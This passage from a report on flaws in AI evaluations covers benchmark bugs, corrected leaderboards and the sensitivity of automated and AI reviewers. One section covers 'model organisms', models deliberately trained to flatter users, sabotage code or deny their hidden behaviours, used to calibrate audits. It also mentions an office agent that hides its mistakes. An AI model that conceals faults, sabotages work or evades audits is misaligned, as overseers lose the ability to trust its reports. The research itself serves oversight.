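| Objects in scenes with other hazards | 650 | 1 | 0 |

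The older code detected falls by comparing an object's position and orientation with a stored reference, which was wrong for the teapots. In scenes with moving obstacles, the simulator placed each teapot at a random angle and saved that angle as the reference. The benchmark then loaded its standard starting scene but kept the old reference. For a typical teapot, the saved angle differed from the angle in the standard scene by 38 to 102 degrees. The mugs' references happened to match the standard scene.

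A second bug made this worse. The code passed the four numbers that describe a rotation in the wrong order, which lowered the threshold for a fall from about 29 degrees to about 11. An auditor who found this bug first and stopped after fixing it would have removed only 227 of the 1,352 false falls, leaving 72% of teapot trials wrong.

In scenes with static obstacles, the object files set the reference about 7 centimetres too high. Every object therefore settled more than 5 centimetres below its reference, which counted as a fall. For three of the objects, Jiang calculated the expected drop from the files and the code alone, and the results matched the simulation to within a tenth of a millimetre.

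These errors penalised better models because the older code checked for falls only after a robot completed its task. To measure the effect, Jiang rescored the same runs of two models, π₀ and SmolVLA, with both versions of the code.

| | π₀ | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 89.4% | 36.0% |
| Older code: cost per success | 7.08 | 10.23 |
| Older code: cost per failure | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| **Older code: average cost** | **6.36** | **3.92** |
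| Newer code: cost per success | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Newer code: cost per failure | 6.96 | 23.71 |
| **Newer code: average cost** | **1.08** | **15.30** |

The average cost is

success rate × cost per success + failure rate × cost per failure.

Under the older code, π₀ had a lower cost than SmolVLA per success and per failure. Its overall average was higher only because it succeeded more than twice as often, and nearly all the cost came from successes. SmolVLA therefore looked safer by 2.44 points under the older code, while π₀ looked safer by 14.22 under the newer code. When Jiang removed falls from the cost, the older code's gap shrank to −0.15, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero.

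Since both versions scored the same movements, the reversal can't come from the models' behaviour. Jiang accepted a replay only if it reproduced the original run exactly. Setting the same random seed would not have been enough, because in another part of the benchmark the two versions produced the same actions in only 121 of 600 SmolVLA runs. The rewrite changed both the definitions of unsafe events and the rules for when to penalise them. A Shapley decomposition attributed about 77% of the shift to the definitions.

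To test the diagnosis, Jiang predicted the fall costs of three models in a new setting before collecting the data, by multiplying the charges against the motionless robot by the number of successes. The actual costs were 2% to 7% higher than predicted. The code capped the charge per run, so they could not have been more than about 17% higher, but they could easily have been far lower if the diagnosis had been wrong. An auditor who had not seen the analysis code also recomputed the reported results from the raw outputs.

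Results from the motionless robot show that the newer code rarely or never reports a false fall, but they don't show that it detects real ones. The maintainers had not repaired the faulty references. The newer code ignores them and checks whether an object tilts by more than 30 degrees, so it would presumably miss an object that drops and lands upright. It also penalizes failed runs heavily. Jiang therefore treats neither ranking as a valid measure of safety. An attempt to check the unsafe-event rules against outside judgments was inconclusive. A separate weakness was that two copies of one language model had replaced the planned human annotators. When one copy was wrong, the other was also wrong 75% of the time, compared with 3% when the first was right.

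A stage swap can also show that a strange score comes from the model. One version of π₀-FAST, another model on the leaderboard, failed all 2,800 of its test runs, which could easily have been a pipeline error. This version was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Jiang ran a second version, whose developers had fine-tuned all the weights, through the same pipeline. It succeeded in 10 of 10 runs, while the LoRA version succeeded in none of 10. The shared software was therefore not at fault, though the LoRA version's settings could still be the problem.

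Outsiders rarely have the raw runs, but published numbers sometimes contain traces of the code that produced them. A quirk in the older version makes the cost on one set of tasks exactly ten times the success rate, and 26 of the leaderboard's 30 entries fit this equation. This is strong circumstantial evidence that most of the published scores came from the faulty code, though it doesn't prove that any single entry did.

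### A pronoun that counted as an answer

A similar fault appeared in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which studied how the software around a model changes its scores on safety benchmarks. In one small comparison on factual questions about AI, scores differed by 48 percentage points between two commercial packages for building agents, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK.

The parser caused most of the gap. When it found no clearly marked answer, it took any standalone capital letter as the answer. With CrewAI, models usually replied with a single letter, which the parser read correctly. With the Agents SDK, they wrote about 765 characters on average, often beginning with words like "I can determine that", and the parser recorded "I" as the answer. Once Gringras restricted the parser to the letters A to E, the gap fell to 15 points, and formatting differences between the replies explained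 the rest. The bug introduced errors of 32 to 41 points, enough to distort the ranking of the packages.

Gringras had also run a specification curve, which repeats an analysis under many reasonable combinations of choices to see whether the conclusion holds. The curve did not reveal the bug. The main curve varied which models and benchmarks to include and how to count unreadable answers, but "I" did not count as unreadable. Gringras found the problem by reading the raw replies beside their scores.

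The same reading exposed a second bug. On BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, the software had left the answer options out of the prompt. Models using these packages therefore never chose the "unknown" option, which made it look as if the packages had made them much more biased. Better grading could not have repaired these results, because the models had answered a different question. Both errors looked like plausible discoveries, and Gringras thinks no one would have caught them without reading the prompts and replies.

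The study's main pipeline had neither bug, but its scores still depended heavily on scoring rules. Taking the last marked answer in a reply instead of the first raised one model's BBQ accuracy from 76.7% to 93.0%. Models also appeared about 20 points less sycophantic when they answered in their own words than when they chose from a list, but this gap is harder to interpret because two stages changed together, the question format and the scorer. A parser scored the multiple-choice answers, while a judge model scored the free text. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to the whole procedure and not to the question format alone.

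### Calibrating on deliberately misaligned models

Control transcripts test the grader, but not whether the scenarios would draw out misbehaviour in the first place. Testing the scenarios requires a model that is known to be misaligned. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers usually have to make one because, with naturally occurring misalignment, they often don't know the truth and can't easily control other variables. They therefore train "model organisms", models with a deliberately planted fault, such as flattering users or sabotaging code under certain conditions.

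An evaluator could plant faults of different kinds and strengths and measure how often the evaluation detects each one. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *r* of episodes and the evaluation flags a share *s* of those episodes, with no false alarms. The chance of at least one flag in *n* independent episodes is

1 − (1 − *rs*)ⁿ.

If the sensitivity *s* is 60%, 100 episodes would have a 95% chance of exposing a model that misbehaves 5% of the time, but only a 45% chance of exposing one that misbehaves 1% of the time. Calibration also changes what a published rate means. A 3% flag rate implies about 5% misbehaviour if the sensitivity is 60%, and about 3% if it is 99%.

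These calculations are reliable only to the extent that planted misalignment resembles natural misalignment. Collins's objection to substitute signals applies here too. A planted fault may be easier to find because the model has no incentive to hide it. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing tools, addresses this by training its models to resist admitting these behaviours when asked directly. *AuditBench* argues that models that confess freely are trivial to detect and poorly resemble concealed misalignment.

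A fault that stays hidden in an interview can still be detected in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 planted models with their originals. Even on unrelated text, the differences between their activations revealed what the extra training had been about. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the training objective much more often than agents that could only talk to the models. The paper concludes that the signals are artificially strong, because ordinary training mixes many goals and leaves weaker, more scattered traces. This is good evidence for the objection, at least for tools that compare a model with an earlier version of itself.

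Other experiments show that planting can also make a fault harder to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted three harmless quirks in a small model using different training methods, and found that how well interpretability tools worked depended strongly on the training method. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that some training methods had damaged their general abilities. Two models each showed a baking quirk in about 71% of cases, but one could still hold a normal conversation while the other repeated itself.

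The damage mattered for the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words. The lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and their natural style of reasoning (0.58). If the 19 models were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 0.47 to 0.90 and 0.17 to 0.82. The real uncertainty is larger because the models have only three quirks among them and all come from one original model. Wang and colleagues found a similar link when they retrained 80 other small models with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most of their general ability.

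A sensitivity measured on planted models may therefore be too high or too low, and the error can differ from one tool to the next. The remedies conflict as well. The study of activation differences recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible to weaken the artificial traces. Wang and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary chat data could make the models worse at conversation and their reasoning less natural. They prefer to blend the trained model with the original:

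new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights.

The planted behaviour has its full strength when *q* is 1 and disappears when *q* is 0. Wang and colleagues use the blend to make planted models more realistic, but an evaluator could also use it to find the weakest fault that an evaluation still detects. Repeating this calibration with several training methods would show how much the estimate depends on the training method.

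None of these experiments directly compares planted misalignment with natural misalignment, and most used small models with simple quirks. Transcripts of real misbehaviour could partly fill this gap, because evaluators can save them and use them as control cases. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts found three of the four 2026 cybersecurity incidents now known. This gives a rough sensitivity of 75% on a very small sample, and the true figure is lower if any incidents remain undiscovered.

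## Published corrections and retractions of AI evaluations

Published corrections record errors that really happened, how far they moved the scores and which checks exposed them. Planting faults, by contrast, tests an instrument only against errors that somebody thought of. Corrections also show how differently evaluators treat a number once they know it is wrong.

### What can happen to a wrong number

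Evaluators issue a correction when they repair a fault and replace the score, while still trying to measure the same thing. A new version deliberately changes the instrument, for example by adding tasks, so scores from the two versions may differ even if both are right. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) describes how Kimi K3.1 Pro lost fourth place on a prominent index about a week after the model's debut, when the index was updated but the model was unchanged.

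Maintainers can also leave a wrong number in place with a note beside it, or withdraw it with or without a replacement. OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Developers sometimes retire a whole test. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Developers can withdraw an explanation too, as Anthropic did with its July account of the cybersecurity incidents.

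In 2023, a preprint by researchers at MIT and elsewhere reported that GPT-4, with suitable prompting, could answer every question in a test set drawn from MIT courses. Three MIT students then read the questions and the code. They found that some questions lacked the information needed to answer them, and that some prompts contained worked examples almost identical to the question. The procedure also tried one prompt after another until GPT-4, grading its own answer against the correct one, accepted it. The researchers soon withdrew the preprint.

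A formal retraction is a public notice from a journal or conference that readers should no longer rely on a paper. Leaderboards, preprints and company reports usually have no editor who could issue one, so what happens to a faulty evaluation is mostly up to the people who made it.

### An agent that HAL graded half the time

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a public ranking of AI agents, built by researchers who had argued for more rigorous agent evaluation. In November 2026, Liu published an audit of HAL and of τ²-bench, a family of customer-service tests with its own leaderboard. Liu used only files the two projects had released, without running any agents or calling any models.

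One of HAL's tests is TAU-bench Airline, in which an agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer. HAL ran nine models on it under two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, written for this benchmark, and the Generalist, meant for any task. On the 41 of 50 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose agent performs much worse on a specialised task than an agent built for it.

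But the benchmark grades an episode only when it formally ends, which happens when the agent calls a closing tool or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist typically sent one last message and exited before the customer could reply, so the grader never ran and the software stored a zero. The exception was when the Generalist had handed the customer to a human along the way, because the handoff call counted as an ending. This is why the benchmark graded only 51% of the Generalist's episodes, against 98% of Tool-Calling's. The ungraded episodes had a median of nine actions, far below any step limit, so the agent had not run out of steps.

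Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's own rule to every episode. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%. With 49% of episodes ungraded, the published 30% was compatible with any accuracy from 30% to 79%. Tool-Calling's scores changed by at most 2.5 points for any model, and the two scaffolds tied over the nine models.

Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks that require no change to the database. The benchmark passes an agent on these tasks whenever it leaves the database alone, even if it does nothing at all. The same leniency applies to Tool-Calling, so the comparison is fair, but the higher score doesn't prove that the Generalist helped those customers. On tasks that require a change, its accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. The evidence there is stronger, because the agent itself made the required change in all 23 newly passed episodes.

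The tie is also an average across models. With every episode graded, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points higher under the Generalist, and OpenAI's o3 scored 11 points lower. Each comparison uses 40 to 82 Generalist episodes, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

Episodes that HAL had already graded served as controls for the replay, which reproduced HAL's verdict for 97% of Tool-Calling's episodes and 84% of the Generalist's. Nearly all the Generalist's mismatches were episodes that had passed under HAL but failed in the replay, so its corrected figure is, if anything, too low.

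### Doubled costs and borrowed actions

HAL also publishes the cost of each run, and many of these figures were double the true amount. The logging software recorded a single model call twice, once for an outer layer of code and once for the inner layer that contacted the provider, and HAL added the two together. Reported usage was exactly twice the real usage in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One row listed $149.98 for a run that had cost $74.99, and either figure is plausible for fifty airline tasks.

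Whether HAL doubled an agent's cost depended on the scaffold and the provider, so the error made some agents look expensive relative to others. Doubling every cost would have preserved the comparison between agents, just as a uniform error preserves correlations. HAL's team had removed duplicate calls when preparing transcripts for its own log analysis, but not when calculating costs. An October 2026 survey from the same group still cited HAL's standardised cost reporting as an example of good shared infrastructure.

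The third fault was that the grader's actions were recorded as the agent's. To check an episode, the grader carries out the reference solution in the same simulated environment, which adds these steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the record showed a complete, correct solution although the agent had used no tools.

Training a model on these records would partly train it on the answer key, because they include the grader's actions. Deleting the end of each record isn't enough, because in some episodes the software added the agent's closing message after the grader had run, leaving the grader's actions in the middle. When Liu replayed the stored actions for tasks with at least two reference steps, the result matched the recorded score in 70% of cases, and in 92% when the grader's actions were removed first.

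### When regrading goes wrong

Regrading saved transcripts is a new measurement with its own possible faults, as three regrades of τ²-bench demonstrate.

| Test | What differed from the original grading | Notice to users | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Repaired grading code | Warning that old and new scores were not comparable | No pass became a fail; one model rose from ninth to a tie for fifth |
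| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | Changes listed, without that warning | Scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points; two models changed places |
| Telecom | Simulated environment rebuilt wrongly | A warning for each failed call, but no error | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The telecom test has a "solo" mode, which the regrading command detected by checking for one agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name. The command therefore rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every replayed customer action failed, but it still printed a score. One score fell from 0.99 to 0.17. A companion file with the expected name regraded to its original score, which isolated the name check as the cause.

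A fall of that size would probably make a developer suspicious. The airline changes are harder to notice because a loss of a few points looks like ordinary variation. Regrading flipped 77 of 800 verdicts, but the flips went in both directions, and many cancelled out in the totals.

Liu reported the three HAL faults on 3 September 2026. Within five weeks the maintainers had reproduced all of them and added notes to the leaderboard. In these notes they warned that some costs are too high and that the Generalist's scores are lower bounds, and they advised users to remove the reference actions from the records. In early November, the faulty scores, costs and records were still in place. People who had already downloaded the records or copied a score into a paper may not see the notes. By then the maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's repair of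 the telecom fault was still waiting for approval.

Liu's first report also contained an error. It counted an episode as graded only if the reference actions came at the end of the record, so it missed 73 graded Generalist episodes in which they came in the middle. Liu posted a correction in the same discussion thread. HAL's team had already withdrawn the results of another scaffold, Few-Shot, after finding in its own log analysis that the worked examples in the prompts included tasks from the test.

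### Faulty questions and wrong answer keys

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, reported that mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The old scores stayed up beside the notice for a month while people checked the flags. According to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, version 2, released in June, corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These 147 problems are 42% of the original 350.

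Chance in sampling can't explain the gap between 5% and 42%. Even if the early second review had covered only 20 problems, a random sample from a collection in which 42% were faulty would contain at most one faulty problem only about once in 3,500 tries. Epoch AI may have applied a stricter standard in 2026, and it added problems after the first estimate. If neither mattered, the second reviewers caught about 5 of every 42 faulty problems, a sensitivity of 12%. They also had less help than the 2026 reviewers, because models were good enough to check the answers by 2026, while in 2024 no model could solve more than 2% of the problems.

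Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the order of the models stayed similar. A simple model explains why. Suppose a share *e* of the problems has a wrong answer key, so that a correct solution counts as a failure, and a model can solve a share *p* of problems of every kind. Then

measured score = (1 − *e*) × *p*.

Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set in version 2. With the wrong answer in the key for a third of the problems, a model of the same ability would have scored 58%. Every model's score shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But anyone relying on the old scores would have badly underestimated how close AI was to mastering these problems.

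Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions in many subjects, had similar problems. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed only 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Subject experts judged each question, and several AI models attempted it eight times. Two independent teams then proposed repairs for the faulty questions, and experts made the final decision.

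Accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points for the seven reported models, and by 30 to 40 points on questions with a corrected problem or answer. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, these gains imply that roughly a quarter of the questions tested had a corrected problem or answer. The rest of the 1,143 revisions presumably changed only the published explanation, which doesn't affect the score. The models' overall ranking stayed the same, except that the revision broke a tie. On the corrected questions alone, however, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first.

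AI models helped find the faults in both collections, which could bias the corrections. If a reviewer looks mainly at questions where strong models disagree with the answer key, the review will find correct answers that the key marked wrong but miss wrong answers that the key marked right, so the corrections will tend to raise scores. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes one of the models they scored. This does not appear to have affected the result, since Alibaba's Qwen gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average of 9.0.

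Agreement among models can still be a good guide to errors in an answer key. In a December 2026 preprint, Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from three developers on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), the key was wrong for 63 of the 69 disputed questions, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. The method can't detect an error in the key that the models also make, and Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes as each other.

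### METR's curve-fitting mistake

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. It estimates this by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on about 230 tasks:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* the model's time horizon and β the steepness of the curve. The fit should simply choose the *h* and β that make the observed results most probable. As METR explained in 2026, its code had also subtracted a penalty of β², which made every curve slightly too flat.

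For a strong model, a flatter curve means a longer horizon. If a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 4 × 4^(1/β) hours. With the same success rate on four-hour tasks, the horizon is 16 hours if the slope β is 1 and 18.7 hours if β is 0.9.

METR fixed the mistake on 3 March 2026, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had made those horizons too long, but it had tended to make weak models' horizons too short. The error therefore exaggerated the difference between old and new models, and so the apparent speed of progress.

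Checking whether the published figures looked reasonable could not have revealed this error. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, and several defensible changes to the analysis affect the results more than the error did. Fitting other curves lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Excluding tasks whose text is public cuts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. METR treats these choices as matters of judgement but the penalty as an error, because the penalty had no good justification.

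METR had also changed its measurement in January, when it added tasks and moved to new software. The LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that this raised the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. Unlike the March repair, the January change didn't mean the earlier figure was wrong, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the two versions separately.

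### Six bugs in a medical safety test

*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) tests whether AI agents act safely in a simulated emergency department. It has 195 tasks with 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, 515 of which concern safety. An agent that fails even one safety criterion gets no reward for that task.

After circulating results from the seventh pilot, Dent found six bugs in the software around the models. One cut a library of 370 medical conditions to five without warning if the full version was unavailable. Another repeated policy text in some prompts, which pushed clinical information out of the space available to the model. A third recorded a patient's transfer as complete before the receiving hospital had acknowledged it. Dent fixed all six and reran the models.

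| | Before the repairs | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, share of runs passed | 26.8% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.4, share of runs passed | 4.6% | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average reward | 0.730 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4, average reward | 0.264 | 0.546 |

Claude is ahead both times, so these figures don't support Dent's description of the outcome as a "qualitative re-ordering" of the two models. Claude's lead fell from 22 to 12 points in runs passed and by about four fifths in average reward.

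Dent also scored the old transcripts with the repaired grading code. This changed 611 verdicts, 602 of them from satisfied to unsatisfied. The old grader ignored some conditions in the criteria, so it passed agents that had met the criteria only in part. Since regrading almost always lowered scores, GPT-5.4's improvement must come from the new runs. Dent's explanation is that GPT-5.4 follows the written description of a tool literally, so it failed when the description was wrong, whereas Claude adapted to the error messages. This is plausible, but Dent repaired the bugs together and never tested them one at a time.

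The new results have known errors as well. Dent replaced a judge model with fixed rules for 44 criteria and compared the verdicts in 264 cases. The verdicts differed in 63 cases, and in 46 of these the judge had passed an agent based on tool calls that do not appear in the log. At first, the rules also wrongly counted a badly formed order for a treatment as an attempt to give it. Dent found this error by reading the records of two runs on which the rules and the judge disagreed.

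### Which faults change the ranking

| Evaluation | Fault | Change in scores | Change in ranking | Who exposed it | Old numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAL, airline test | Half of one scaffold's episodes ungraded | +13 points for that scaffold | A clear gap became a tie | An outsider | Still shown, with a note |
| FrontierMath | Errors in 42% of problems | Higher for all models | Little | Its developer | Kept as a separate version |
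| Humanity's Last Exam | Faulty questions and answers | +8 to +12 points | None overall | Another company | Original set still exists beside the revised one |
| METR's time horizons | Unintended penalty in the fit | Up to −20% for recent models | Smaller gap between old and new models | Not stated | Replaced |
| HealthCraft | Six software bugs | −2 points for one model, +8 for the other | Same order, smaller gap | Its developer | Declared invalid and replaced |

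Faulty questions lowered every model's score but mostly did not change their ranking. Comparisons changed more when a fault's effect depended on how an agent behaved, such as how it ended a conversation or how literally it read a tool's description. In the robot benchmark VLA-Arena, for example, the scoring code penalised successful runs, which reversed the order of two models. An evaluator who changes scaffolds or compares very different agents therefore has more reason to doubt the ranking than one who gives every model the same list of questions.

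In each case, whoever found the error had access to something more detailed than the score: raw logs, individual questions, saved actions or the code that fitted the curve.

### What published corrections leave out

A list of known errors gives little indication of how many exist. Liu found several within a few days on two well-maintained leaderboards and expects that undiscovered errors outnumber known ones. Liu acknowledges basing this expectation on how evaluation software works rather than on a survey. The two leaderboards are not a random sample, since Liu chose which ones to inspect.

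Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Auditors could do the same with errors. If one auditor finds 8 faults in an evaluation, a second finds 6, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is

8 × 6 / 4 = 12.

The two auditors have found 10 faults between them, so about two would remain undiscovered. This assumes that they search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both overlook faults in, say, the scenario files, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

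Nobody knows how many audits found no errors, because an auditor who finds a leaderboard sound has little to publish. The known cases exaggerate how common serious errors are if most audits end that way, but understate it if few evaluations are audited, and the published record is compatible with both.

Counting corrections also penalises openness. Suppose one group's evaluations contain 5 errors, and it publishes its logs, so readers find 80% of them. Another group's evaluations contain 20 errors, but it publishes only scores, so readers find 5%. The first group will have four known errors and the second will have one, although the second made four times as many. HAL is in the first group's position, since Liu could audit it only because its team had released the records of its runs. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) likewise lists "a modelling error correction" among the organisation's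 published work.

Errors that hide misbehaviour may also be underrepresented, since people have less reason to investigate a reassuring result. Most alignment evaluations have no answer key that a stronger model or a mathematician could check, so faults like those in FrontierMath would be harder to prove.

Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail containing the results of audits, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. If evaluators published this for every audit, including those that found no errors, readers could at least work out how often audits find errors.

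## Whether automated checks give false confidence

People found most of these published errors by examining logs, questions or code, which show more detail than a score. Most evaluators don't have time to do this by hand for every run, so they leave much of it to automated checks. The table applies the common kinds of check to the office agent that hides its mistakes.

| Check | How it works | A fault it can catch | A fault it can miss |
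|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Runs one piece of code on an input with a known output | A parser that fails on a standard reply | A reply format that the programmer never thought of |
| Schema or range check | Confirms that every record has the right fields and possible values | A deception rate of 140% | Ungraded episodes stored as zero |
| Judge-agreement statistic | Measures how often two graders give the same verdict | A judge with erratic verdicts | A lie that both judges excuse |
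| AI review | Has a language model look for mistakes in code, data or a report | A chart that contradicts the text | A missing step that nothing in the text hints at |
| AI search | Has a language model pick out transcripts of a certain kind | An attempted break-in | A break-in in a transcript outside the search |

The worry is that a clean result makes people more confident than it should. The argument has four premises:

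1. A check finds only the kinds of fault that its designers had in mind.
2. Evaluators rarely measure its sensitivity.
3. People take a pass to mean that the evaluation is sound.
4. They then look less closely themselves.

The first premise is nearly true by definition for unit tests and range checks. It fits AI review less well, because an evaluator can ask a model to look for any problem. But a narrow request can bring the limitation back. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that models given a specific task leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise mention.

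### What a pass is worth

Suppose 40% of evaluation pipelines contain a serious error, and a check wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Let *p* be the share of pipelines with an error, *s* the check's sensitivity and *f* its false-alarm rate. Then

P(error | pass) = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

If the check catches 60% of the errors, a pass leaves a 0.16/(0.16 + 0.54), or 23%, chance of an error. If it catches only 10%, the chance is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.54), or 40%, the same as before the check ran. A pass is evidence of soundness only when *s*, the share of errors the check catches, is greater than *f*, the share of sound results it wrongly flags. An evaluator who doesn't know *s* therefore can't tell whether a pass is evidence of soundness.

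Whether the check does harm depends on how people respond to it. Suppose manual review would catch half of all errors, and people repair every error that they or the check finds. The table shows the share of all pipelines that still contain an error after these repairs.

| Errors the check catches | Chance of an error after a pass | Errors remaining if people still catch half of the rest | Errors remaining if people stop looking |
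|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 40% | 18% | 36% |
| 60% | 23% | 8% | 16% |
| 90% | 7% | 2% | 4% |

With a check that catches 60% of errors, people who stopped looking would still leave fewer errors (16%) than careful people with no check (20%). With a check that catches 10%, they would leave far more (36%). The gain from the 10% check disappears if people's detection rate falls from 50% to 44%. The concern about false confidence is therefore serious for checks with low sensitivity and mostly wrong for good ones.

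### How many planted errors AI reviewers catch

To measure how well AI reviewers catch errors, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 real papers, 15 on astrophysics and 15 on machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency. They ranged from subtle, such as a changed second decimal, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The table shows the share of these errors that some of the twelve reviewing systems caught.

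| System | Instructions | Machine learning, all errors | Astrophysics, all errors | Astrophysics, numbers | Astrophysics, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11% | 12% | 13% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 64% | 61% | 80% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 81% | 61% | 80% | 18% |
| Claude Code, an agent with tools | One sentence | 34% | 29% | 42% | 9% |
| Claude Code, an agent with tools | Detailed | 73% | 61% | 91% | 27% |
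| Skepthical, built by the researchers | Its own | 77% | 71% | 80% | 47% |

The sensitivities of 10% and 60% in the calculation are therefore realistic. Given the same one-sentence request to referee a paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a sensitivity close to 10% and GPT-5.5 had one close to 60%. The statement "an AI reviewed the data" could describe either review.

Instructions also mattered, though less than the choice of model. Given the same one-sentence request, three models differed by about 50 percentage points. Detailed instructions raised Claude Code's detection rate by 32 points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning, but GPT-5.5's by only 1 and 17. Claude Code had the same model and tools in both cases, but with one sentence of instructions it only read each astrophysics paper and replied, while with detailed instructions it also wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check calculations.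 It never downloaded the cited papers, although it could have. Skepthical has to retrieve them, which probably explains its large lead on citations in astrophysics. That lead disappeared in machine learning, perhaps because the other models had already been trained on the literature.

The false-alarm figures are harder to use because they are shares of comments, whereas *f* in the formula is the share of sound pipelines that get a flag. For most systems, judges considered fewer than 10% of the comments on unaltered papers clearly false, but the share was much higher for mathematical comments, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical made 106 comments on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, so if any comment counted as a flag, hardly any paper would pass. Someone has to decide which comments matter, and the check then depends partly on that person's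 judgement.

Language models also planted the errors and decided whether each review had caught them. A human checked those decisions for only one paper. The judges were unanimous in the first round 93.5% of the time, but that is another agreement statistic, and it can't reveal a mistake they all made. *FLAWS*, a 2025 benchmark of 713 paper-error pairs, also used language models to insert the errors.

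In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of eleven systems caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Litvak reports that the best configuration in a similar study across eight subject areas reached 71.6%. These percentages depend heavily on the choice of errors. The models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he made them harder to find, partly by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes.

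Together, the eleven systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One deletion, for example, removed a paper's statement that it had reported every measure and exclusion. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing any given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. The actual rate of 7 in 100 is a clear sign that they tend to miss the same errors, probably because every system is worse at detecting what is absent. This weakness matters for alignment evaluations, where a missing scenario file or grade can make a model look honest.

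AI review of code can be weak. In a preliminary experiment in *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave a DeepSeek model 30 pairs of functions, each containing a function with a known security flaw and its repaired version. The model judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs, while guessing at random on each function would average 7.5. Adding true facts from a code-analysis program raised the number to 11. Turning those facts into a checklist lowered it to five or six, because the model tended to call a function safe once it had worked through the list. The sample is small and covers one model, but the checklist result resembles the false confidence that automated checks are said to give.

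Several groups have measured the sensitivity of AI reviewers, but false alarms get less attention. Litvak did not measure them, and Zubeldia and colleagues found that only one of the eleven earlier studies they compared had tested for them properly. Stronger models have appeared since these experiments, so current reviewers may catch more errors.

### A search and a monitor that missed incidents

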